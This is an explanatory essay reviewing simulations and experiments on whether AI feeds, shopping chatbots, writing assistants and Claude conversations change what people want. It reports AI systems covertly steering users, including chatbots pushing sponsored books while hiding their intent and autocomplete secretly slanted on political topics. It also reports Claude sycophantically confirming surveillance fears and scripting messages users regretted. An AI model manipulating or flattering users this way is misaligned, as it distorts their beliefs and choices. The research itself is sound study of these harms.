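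We also can't infer from the simulation how long the process would take in real life, because a step has no fixed length. 40,000 steps would take about 110 years if each step is a day, but a little over two years if each step is a message and Ruth and her assistant exchange 50 messages a day.

### People who get bored

The calculation also assumes that every change in what Ruth likes lasts until something else reverses it. But the preferences that students formed while choosing between job offers faded within a week.

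Suppose that Ruth's liking has a usual level, and that each day a fraction r of its distance from that level disappears. Her average liking then rises only until the daily nudge balances the daily return, at a distance of d / r. With d = 0.05 and r = 0.05, that is 1 point. Random changes will typically keep her about 3 points away from the average in either direction, so the nudges never win, even if they continue for the rest of her life. To match the random movement they would need:

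r < 2 × (d / s)² = 0.005

At that rate, a change in taste would take about 140 days to fade by half. The argument therefore depends heavily on how long small changes in taste last, which only experiments can establish.

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, built simulations around three effects that psychologists have found in people:

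- **Familiarity.** People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. In one experiment with pictures of invented products, each extra viewing raised people's ratings of a product's shape by 0.2 points out of 7. The increase was only 0.03 when something drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.
- **Reinforcement.** People return to things that turned out better than expected and avoid things that turned out worse.
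- **Adaptation.** Pleasure fades toward a usual level. In one study, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it.

With reinforcement, the simulated users eventually got bored with their favourite kind of content if the system always recommended it. They liked it more at first, but their expectations also rose. Once the content stopped being better than expected, an ordinary disappointment was enough to start a decline, and they lost nearly all interest in it before taking up something else. With adaptation alone, users returned to their usual tastes whatever the system recommended.

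Curmei and colleagues criticise earlier models that predict unlimited growth in a taste. They also think a model is unlikely to match real behaviour if people in it end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time. Mitelut and colleagues' third simulation produces this second result, so the criticism applies to it too.

The familiarity effect does give Mitelut and colleagues some support. When the system always recommended the item with the highest predicted rating, users' tastes moved toward that item and stayed there, but their tastes kept shifting when the system chose more randomly. So a psychologically plausible model can still produce narrowing, depending on which effect is stronger and how the system chooses. Curmei and colleagues did not test their models on data from a real recommender system, and they know of no psychological evidence for the cycles of boredom.

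The simulated person also has no friends and never objects to a suggestion. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how people's choices and the effects of what they see can reinforce each other, but notes that this process doesn't always escalate and that other experiences and social conditions can weaken it. Ruth's sister could be one such influence. The paper also notes that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. If Ruth keeps asking about careers, the assistant's developers can't assume that she would have been as interested in them without the assistant.

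### Fewer options and less agency

Suppose the simulation is right and Ruth ends up nearly always choosing one option. Whether she has lost agency depends partly on why its value rose. The assistant might have made the option better, as a city might improve its busiest tram line until hardly anybody takes the bus. Ruth would then have good reason to prefer it, as the tram passengers do. Or the assistant might have left the option as it was and made Ruth like it more. The simulation uses a single number for the value of an option, so it can't distinguish an improvement in the option from a change in Ruth's preferences.

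The formula also works badly for people who knowingly choose a narrower life. If a violinist dropped her other hobbies to practise, the formula would penalise an assistant for helping her, and only a large enough gain in her music could outweigh the penalty.

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mouse in a small grid, whose squares contain basic food, better food, company, danger or something unknown. An AI system trying to maximise the mouse's rewards removes the dangerous square, which is helpful, but then removes others until the mouse has only what it needs to survive. The mouse may be content, but it can no longer discover that it would have liked the unknown square.

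This is a good reason to give some weight to options that a person isn't using. Ruth might be happy in a town with one employer until that employer closes. But the argument doesn't show that every loss of an unused option is a loss of agency.

A system can also increase the variety of what people choose by deliberately steering them. Curmei and colleagues designed a system that recommended only items in the direction in which a user's tastes had just moved. This kept people's tastes moving, and they consumed more varied content and rated it more highly than under an ordinary system with the same kind of random choice. The system did better on the usual measures of engagement and diversity, but a company that monitored only the number of different things Ruth chose would miss the steering.

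### The cost of looking ahead

To use the formula, an AI system would have to predict how each action affects every goal of everyone involved. If it considered 10 possible actions at each of five steps, it would have 100,000 sequences to compare. If Ruth had 20 goals, it would have to predict 2 million values for her, and more for her sister.

Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is difficult, and they aim to protect agency only as far as the available computing power allows. They also expect solutions that preserve agency to be harder to find for complicated decisions than for minor ones, such as what to watch. They argue that this is a different kind of problem from checking whether an answer is true or matches what the user intended. In their view, an AI system could protect people's agency even if its answers weren't truthful and people couldn't understand how it works.

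The amount of computation alone is not a decisive objection, because a system could use rough estimates and ignore unlikely sequences. Choosing the values of f is a harder problem. Somebody has to decide how much closeness to her sister contributes to Ruth's agency, and Ruth seems the obvious person to ask. But Mitelut and colleagues want to remove live human feedback from safety evaluations as far as possible, because a very capable system could influence that feedback. They would instead have AI systems evaluate their own effects on people. If such a system underestimated the value of Ruth's family life, her objections might do little to correct it, which would also be a loss of agency.

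The paper's summary fairly calls the simulations "relatively trivial". They show that narrowing can happen when a system keeps pushing, the changes last and nobody resists. This is a useful warning because the simulated system wasn't deceptive or trying to gain power. But the summary also says that AI systems "are guaranteed" to reduce human agency, arguing that a system balancing several objectives will keep giving up some of them for ones that are easier to satisfy. A simulation with four options can't establish this, especially since one plausible change, letting tastes return to their usual level, can keep the nudges from ever succeeding.

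### Later models with many users

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They then simulated two more years with eight recommender systems, which they retrained every month on the simulated choices. They also varied how often the simulated users followed the recommendations, from never to always.

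The Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations were listening to more varied music at the end of the two years. On Amazon, the effect was smaller and depended on the system. But individual variety fell over time in both groups, whether people followed the recommendations always, sometimes or never.

Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline to the feedback loop between people and the recommender system. But the result for people who never followed a recommendation suggests that, at least within the model, habit could have narrowed their choices without any AI system. When simulated people chose for themselves, 40% of the items they considered came from their own past choices, 40% were generally popular, and only 20% were items they had never tried. Mitelut and colleagues' second simulation left habit out, which may be one reason all four options stayed in use.

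The recommendations had a clearer effect on Amazon customers as a group. With one system, the concentration of purchases on a few items, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Coffee, the most popular item, sold 36% more when people followed that system's recommendations 80% of the time rather than 20%. People can therefore become more alike even if each still buys a reasonable variety of things.

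*LLM Biases* (2026) reports a related result for AI agents that choose on people's behalf. In its model, the long-run diversity of recommendations depends on how much of the training data comes from people's own choices rather than choices they left to an agent. If Ruth's assistant made most of her purchases, the next version of the system would learn largely from the assistant's choices.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model the same kind of loop for beliefs. Many people try to estimate some unknown quantity. Each makes her own observations and also consults a language model, which learns from what all of them believe. People treat the model's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The group becomes permanently stuck on a false belief when:

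(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much weight the language model gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is how much weight each person gives to the model's. The left-hand side measures how strongly the group's opinions return to it through the model. If it is above 1, this feedback grows with each round until it outweighs new observations, while below 1 the feedback fades and people eventually find the truth. With 100 people, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1 for the group to get stuck on its existing opinions, though Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows.

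This threshold makes the model more informative than one in which any steady nudge eventually succeeds, because it shows what people could change. Users could trust the language model less, or its developers could train it less on users' opinions. But the result applies to beliefs about questions with a right answer. Whether Ruth should care more about her career than about her sister has no right answer, so the result doesn't carry over directly to preferences.

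Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of a loop in about 840,000 real conversations with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages. Over the year, this variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times a new version of a model replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures fell after new versions arrived, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why variety dropped.

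## Do recommendations and suggestions from AI change what people want?

The designers of a simulation decide how much its simulated people change, so measuring the influence of feeds, recommendations and writing tools requires experiments with real people. Researchers have now run several large experiments, but these measure different things, and readers can easily mistake evidence that AI changed what people chose for evidence that it changed what they want.

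### From a choice to a goal

Suppose Ruth's music app starts recommending jazz. She plays an album because it is at the top of the screen, which is a momentary choice. If asked that evening, she may say she likes jazz more than she used to, which is a stated attitude. If she cancels the app and still looks for jazz six months later, she has acquired a taste that persists without the app. And if she starts saving for a saxophone and two years of lessons, she has a new long-term goal.

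Each of these can happen without the next. Ruth might play jazz for a year only because the app keeps offering it, then go back to folk music the week she cancels. Mitelut and colleagues worry mainly about lasting tastes and goals, but most experiments measure choices and stated attitudes because they are much easier to measure.

### Switching a feed off and on

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta changed what some people saw on Facebook and Instagram. In one experiment, they replaced the usual feed, which an algorithm selects and orders, with a chronological one. In others, they showed people fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources, or no political ads. People given the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but surveys detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarization. *Opinion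 dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes similar results for the experiments on reshared posts and like-minded sources.

The experiment could have missed a lasting effect on people's views, though many people took the result as good news about feed algorithms. All of the participants had already been using the algorithm, perhaps for years. If it had moved everyone's views by five points in the first few months and the change had lasted, removing the algorithm for half of them would show no difference between the two halves, just as if it had never had any effect.

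An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, could distinguish these possibilities because some participants had not been using the algorithmic feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023. About three quarters started on the algorithmic feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

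Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions. 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also about seven percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off did not cause a similar shift in the other direction, which matches what the academics found at Meta.

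Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. They would still see those accounts after switching to a chronological feed. After the experiment, the researchers checked what each person's chronological feed would contain. Conservative accounts wrote about 15% of the posts for people who had stayed on the chronological setting and about 24% for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm.

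This is the closest any of the feed experiments comes to measuring a persistent taste, but it falls short. A person follows an account with one click and remains a follower without doing anything more, so she may still follow accounts that no longer interest her. The samples are also small. The researchers could see which accounts 2,387 people followed, and each of the two groups that started on the chronological feed included fewer than 300 of those people. In one group 11.7% followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% in the other, a difference of roughly ten people.

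The asymmetry may also arise because people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed react differently to an algorithm than people who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues checked that differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics did not account for the result, but they acknowledge that differences in personality might.

Participants knew which feed they were using because they had to select it themselves, but they may not have known that it contained more conservative posts or that it was affecting their opinions.

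### Why the feed experiments disagree

Neither switch in Gauthier's experiment affected how people felt about the opposing party, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed those feelings on the same platform within a week, as reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In the summer of 2024, they had 1,256 Democrats and Republicans install a browser extension that reordered their feeds on X. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or disregard for democracy, such as support for political violence. The extension moved these posts further down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

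Participants rated their warmth toward people in the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. These are small changes on the scale, though Piccardi and colleagues calculate that American partisans' feelings took about three years to cool by that much. The margin of error for the 2.1-degree increase runs from almost nothing to four degrees. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the calmer feed, but no clear difference in their emotions remained after the experiment. About 74% said the extension had made no difference to their experience of X, so most did not notice the change.

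The two experiments differ in what they changed. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts in a feed. Switching between X's own feeds changes almost everything at once. The algorithmic feed had fewer than half as many posts from news outlets, more from activists, and more entertainment. Some of these changes could make people more hostile and others less, so they may have cancelled out. Feelings about parties are also fairly rigid, while many people had no long-standing opinion about a prosecution that had just begun.

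The effect also depends on the platform and the year. In 2023, X's algorithmic feed promoted conservative posts more than its chronological feed did, even to Democrats. Democrats' views hardly moved, and most of the effect came from Republicans and independents. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might have polarized people without changing the average view. So we shouldn't expect the same result from Facebook in 2020 or from X after its next update.

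If a feed's effects accumulated day by day, as in Mitelut and colleagues' simulation, six months with a different feed should move people about 26 times as far as a week would. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test so far, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people on X, Facebook and Reddit. Thousands of them had their feeds changed by five algorithms that promoted things like constructive posts, reliable news or content that both parties would find interesting, while a control group kept the ordinary feeds. Participants did not know which version they had.

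The new algorithms narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one by about 1.5 degrees. On a broader index of polarization, the effect was only 0.03 standard deviations. The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, or empathy with the other side. People spent slightly more time on X and slightly less on the other two platforms.

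After six months, the effect was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. This counts against the idea that the effect simply builds up over time, but the comparison is rough. The algorithms were different, and the extension worked only on computers, so participants who also used these platforms on their phones saw the ordinary feeds there. Like the week-long experiment, this one measured stated attitudes. The final survey took place while the altered feeds were still running, so we don't know whether those attitudes would have lasted.

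### Ratings of something already seen

Attitudes toward politicians depend partly on beliefs about them, so a shift in attitude may come from a change in belief. Enjoyment of a television programme is closer to a pure preference, particularly once somebody has watched it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences*, showed people a recommender system's rating of a programme and asked for their own rating immediately after they watched it. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the system's ratings. People's own ratings moved in the same direction, in proportion to the change.

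The viewers had just seen the programme and could judge it for themselves, but they seem to have built their preference partly from the number on the screen, as Slovic's account would predict. The effect depended on how reliable they thought the system was, which suggests that they treated the number as evidence about their own taste and were not just repeating the last figure they had seen.

This also causes a problem for the companies that run these systems, because a system that learns from ratings its own predictions have influenced will seem more accurate than it is. But a rating given straight after a programme is a stated attitude and may be very short-lived. A better sign of changed taste would be whether people sought out similar programmes a month later without seeing any ratings.

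### Shopping assistants with something to sell

A shopping assistant can describe products as well as rank them. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) was a proof of concept in which an assistant running on GPT-4 asked people about their preferences and then subtly steered them toward one product. In early 2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, reported a much larger experiment. In it, 2,012 American e-book readers picked a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles.

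The researchers secretly chose a fifth of the books at random to count as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others talked with one of five recent language models, which either described all the books neutrally or tried to sell the sponsored ones. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

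| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Average score for identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

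Putting sponsored books first, whether on a search page or in a chat, made little difference, as people chose them about as often as the 20% expected from random picks. Active promotion roughly tripled the share, and the results were similar for all five models. Anyone who noticed no bias, which was most people, got an identification score of zero. Only 22% of those who talked with the openly promotional chatbot said they had noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

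The warning and labels raised the identification score but reduced the chatbot's influence by only about six points, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to what the chatbot was saying. Ruth can learn from a label that somebody has paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot has given the book an extra paragraph and found fault with each of its rivals.

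The chatbots worked this way much of the time. They wrote about 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, and often added caveats to the rest. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot disparaged or neglected the alternatives. Extravagant praise had no clear link with people's choices, perhaps because nearly every conversation contained it. The researchers did not vary these tactics, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. If they did, Ruth would protect herself better by asking what is good about the books she is about to reject than by checking the claims about the book she is buying.

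Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people's preferences lasted beyond the initial choice by offering them $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear differences between the groups. They conclude that the chatbots generated "genuine conviction", reasoning that people would otherwise have given up books they didn't really want.

That seems too strong. In every group, most people preferred a dollar to a book that cost about $7 on average, so few of them felt strongly about their choice. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random from those that matched each person's request, so a sponsored book should have suited that person about as well as the others. We would therefore expect people to keep sponsored and unsponsored books equally often even if the chatbot had only swayed a choice between books they liked equally. This makes the result less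 alarming as evidence about preferences, but it also shows how easily an assistant can determine what people choose when several options are about equally good.

When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share of people who kept their book fell by about one point in the search group and about five points in the groups that had talked with a promotional chatbot. Only about a third had kept their book at first, so the five-point fall is roughly one in seven of them. Some people evidently cared about how they had come to want the book. The researchers did not check whether those who still kept their books read them.

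The promotional chatbots also differ from the advertising people usually see. Qiu and Mei (2026) report in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that the major AI services that carry advertisements keep them visibly separate from the system's answers. In Salvi's experiment, the versions that only moved sponsored books to the top had little effect. The promotional chatbots' larger effects show what a company could achieve if it instructed its assistant to sell.

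### Suggestions while writing

A writing assistant influences people in a less obvious way, because it suggests words for them to use as their own. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone, while GPT-3, an early language model, suggested how to continue whenever the other participants paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

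People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains only some of this. People wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves. Those who finished quickly were influenced most, but the assistant also affected people who spent four to six minutes on the task.

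In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The survey measured stated attitudes within minutes. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it.

Jakesch and colleagues also asked people at the end what they had thought before they started writing. The answers differed between the groups by about 14% of a standard deviation, although random assignment should have made the groups' original opinions nearly equal. Some people seem to have changed their memory of their old opinion to fit their new one. The effect is small, but it is another reason for Ruth not to rely on her memory of what she used to want.

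*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later, stronger test by some of the same researchers. Sterling Williams-Ceci and her colleagues conducted two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote about standardised tests in schools, some of them with an assistant that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, that group's attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote alone. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. The list had less effect than the live suggestions, so new information can't be the whole explanation.

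The attitudes of people who did not accept a single suggestion, about 30% of the group, also shifted. These people chose to ignore the assistant, so they are not a random sample. But in Jakesch's experiment, the people who turned down suggestions were mostly those who disagreed with the assistant. If that was also true here, we would expect this group to be further from the assistant's view than the control group, but it was closer. Seeing the suggestions may have been enough to influence them.

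In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks in advance, which avoided relying on their memory. The topics were the death penalty, votes for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Warning participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling them about it afterwards.

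Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find that the assistant's arguments come to mind more easily. The first two would make the effect similar to choice blindness, in which people who explained a false answer moved further toward it. They might also explain why warnings fail, because people who know the suggestions are biased can distrust them but have less reason to distrust their own essays. However, neither fits the people who accepted no suggestions, unless the assistant also influenced the sentences they wrote themselves.

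The experiments did not test how long the shifts last, or whether they grow with daily use of the same assistant. Participants also had to write about a subject that many of them probably hadn't thought about recently. Someone emailing her sister about a subject they have argued over for years may be harder to influence.

Suggestions can also influence people in ways that many would welcome. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which people evaluated a job candidate called either John or Jennifer and proposed a salary. They offered Jennifer less than John when the AI system suggested neutral words or words about her warmth. When it suggested words about analytical skill and confidence, the gap largely disappeared. The salary was a choice made at the time, and no one had argued with the evaluators about fairness. The method is the same as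 in the experiments on political opinions, whether or not we approve of the result.

### Do people become more alike?

If millions of people use the same assistant, we might expect their opinions and writing to converge. The experiments on attitudes don't establish this, because a group can change its average opinion without its members becoming more similar. Suppose a person's opinion is x before she uses the assistant and x′ afterwards, and the assistant's own position is m. The influence could work in either of two ways:

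x′ = x + c

x′ = x + w × (m − x)

In the first case, everyone moves the same distance, c, so two people who were 40 points apart stay 40 points apart. In the second, everyone moves a fraction w of the way toward the assistant's position, so with w = 0.1 they end up 36 points apart. Either could produce an average shift of half a point. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions, which could push the two sides further apart.

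The evidence about style is more direct but still limited. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter, more predictable texts and used more standard phrases. This may be partly because those systems suggested the most likely next words. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that phrases typical of chatbots and predictive text, such as "let me check and get back to you", are becoming more common in conversation. People used that phrase long before chatbots existed, so it is hard to know how much of the increase is due to AI.

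Style also matters less for agency than ideas do. Ruth and her friends would lose little if they all wrote politer emails, but it would be worse if they all considered the same three careers. Qiu and colleagues found a decline in the variety of ideas among GPT-4 users, which is more relevant here, but they had no comparison group of people who did not use AI.

### Learning a machine's bias

Most of these experiments involve a single session, so they can't show what happens when people keep returning to the same system. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had people work with an AI system for hundreds of trials. They studied judgements with right answers, which made bias easy to measure.

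First, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition system on these answers. It answered "sad" for 65% of new sets, amplifying the small bias in its training data.

The system amplifies the bias because training rewards accuracy. Suppose 53% of the answers in the training data are "sad", and nothing in the pictures helps to predict which ones. A system that always answers "sad" will be right 53% of the time, while one that gives mixed answers will be right about half the time. The system therefore learns to answer "sad" every time. It did this when the researchers trained it on random answers with the same slight imbalance. When they trained it on nearly perfect answers with the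 same imbalance, it did not amplify the bias. The noisier people's judgements are, the more accuracy a system gains by exaggerating a tendency they share.

A new group of people then did the task with this system. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the system's, and could change theirs. When the system disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Their first answers also shifted toward "sad", even though they gave these before seeing the system's answer for that set. They answered "sad" 50% of the time before working with the system, 51% in the first block of trials with it, and 61% in the last.

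People who saw answers from other people did not become more biased, partly because no human group was as biased as the system. People also followed the system less when they thought it was a person, and followed other people more when they thought those people were an AI system.

Accurate systems had the opposite effect. In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots was travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while an algorithm that always guessed too high pulled their own estimates upward. The two algorithms influenced people about equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

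Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which biased people train biased systems that make people more biased still. The faces experiment covers one round of that loop. In that round, the system amplified the bias, and people moved toward the system's level of bias without going beyond it. For the effect to snowball, someone would have to train the next system on answers from people the first one had influenced. Developers train new models partly on text that people wrote with the help of older ones, but they also use much other data, which could slow or stop the loop.

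A further experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the people it showed were white men. Participants who looked at these pictures became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants who looked at abstract patterns instead did not become more likely to do so.

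These are all judgements about what is true or likely, not wants. They could still affect what people want, since a young woman who thinks that financial managers don't look like her may never consider becoming one. The same learning process could also change preferences directly. If an assistant always ranked career above family in its advice, Ruth might start to rank them that way before she asked it. But there is no right way to rank them, so nobody could use an error score, as in the dots task, to tell whether the assistant was improving her judgement or distorting it.

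### What a longer experiment would need

The experiments show that AI can change people's choices and stated attitudes, usually without their noticing. None of them measured long-term goals or tested whether a new taste remained after the system was taken away. Salvi and colleagues call for studies that follow people over repeated conversations, and Dolan says it is unclear whether the attitude shifts in Williams-Ceci's experiments last for weeks or months.

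Such a study would have to ask people what they want before they start using a system, give it to a randomly chosen half, and ask both halves again some time after taking it away. Cost is one obstacle. As a rule of thumb, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, researchers need about this many people in each group:

n = 16 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.12, the size of the attitude shift on X, would take about 1,100 people per group. But if only a third of the effect remained a month later, as roughly happened with political persuasion by GPT-4o, d would be 0.04 and each group would need 10,000. People also drop out. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. At that rate, a study that needed 20,000 people at the end would have to start with about 90,000. Measuring each person's wants beforehand would reduce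 these numbers, perhaps by a lot, because researchers could look at changes within each person.

Finding a comparison group may be harder than paying for one. Gauthier's results suggest that researchers can't simply ask existing users to stop, because the system's effects on them may persist. They need people who have not yet started using it. Even those people have friends, colleagues and newspapers that use AI, so some of its influence will still reach them, and the study will underestimate the total effect. The best opportunity is probably when a company launches a new kind of assistant. The company could give some randomly chosen customers access a year before the others and ask both groups about their plans at the beginning and end of that year.

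## What happens when people hand personal decisions to AI assistants?

In the experiments on feeds and shopping assistants, researchers chose which way to push people and measured how far AI moved them. People facing a personal decision often ask the assistant to choose for them. After thinking about the job offer for four evenings, Ruth might type "tell me what to do", and the assistant might make the choice for her.

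### Three kinds of distortion

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

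In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit her job. Claude might give her a false idea of which other jobs would suit her (reality distortion). She might start to care more about titles and pay than about the creative work she really values (value judgement distortion). Or she might send a cover letter Claude wrote that leaves out her real reasons for applying (action distortion).

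A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values. The researchers therefore measured disempowerment potential, meaning how far a conversation risks distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. On the scale for actions, Ruth would score "none" if Claude helped her work out her goals and she made the decision herself. Asking "should I send this now?" would be mild. Regularly asking what to do about important matters would be moderate, and handing over many decisions in several parts of her life would be severe.

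The scale for reality mostly describes what Claude does, from correcting misunderstandings to confirming delusions. The other two scales depend heavily on how much the user delegates, so a user could score high on them even if all of Claude's advice was good.

### How common it is

A small AI model first set aside the conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233. These are the approximate rates among all 1.5 million:

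| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

The potential for distortion varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of all conversations. The screening partly explains the low rate for software, because a programmer who let Claude make every design decision would probably not count.

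To check Claude's ratings, a person rated 50 other conversations on seven scales. Three scales covered the kinds of distortion, and four covered conditions that might make them more likely, such as dependence on the assistant. Claude's rating matched the person's exactly in 74% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96%.

This check is too small to confirm the rarest rates. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1% of those that Claude Opus 4.5 rated. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in a hundred as "severe", those mistakes could account for nearly all of the 1,140, and a check of 50 conversations would more likely than not miss an error that rare. In a separate test, the screening step also discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, which would make the rates too low. The rates are best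 read as rough orders of magnitude, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. Even so, they calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

### What people did next

In these conversations, Claude was more likely to agree too readily with what the user already believed, especially about what somebody else was thinking, than to invent facts, which it seldom did. In some severe cases, it told people who thought they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". It also called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and wrote romantic messages for people to send word for word, telling them how many hours to wait first. Users usually asked for these things and rarely objected to the answers.

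The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 720 conversations (0.048% of the total) and of distorted actions in about 270 (0.018%), but none for value judgements. The belief cases equal about a tenth of the number of conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and the action cases about a fiftieth of the number with the same potential for action distortion.

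In one group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. Some of the messages damaged the relationship.

Most people who had adopted false beliefs did not express regret, even when they had lost money or ended relationships because of those beliefs, so regret is a poor way to detect distortion. It is probably least reliable for detecting changes in values, because someone whose values have shifted, as Ruth's might after two years of conversations, will judge her decision by the new ones. We can infer very little from the absence of detected cases about whether Claude changes what people value.

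The method probably missed other cases too, because many people who regret following Claude's advice never return to say so. It also analyzed each transcript separately, so someone who asked one question a day for a year would look the same as someone who had asked only once.

### Why users approve

Sharma and colleagues applied the same scales to more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs up. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential. It was also higher where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but much lower where they seemed to have acted against their values.

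These ratings don't prove that people like losing control. Someone who asks for a message to send to her ex gets what she wanted when the assistant writes one, and nobody knows how she would have rated the assistant if it had first asked what she wanted to say. But a developer who trained an assistant on such ratings could end up rewarding it for taking over people's decisions.

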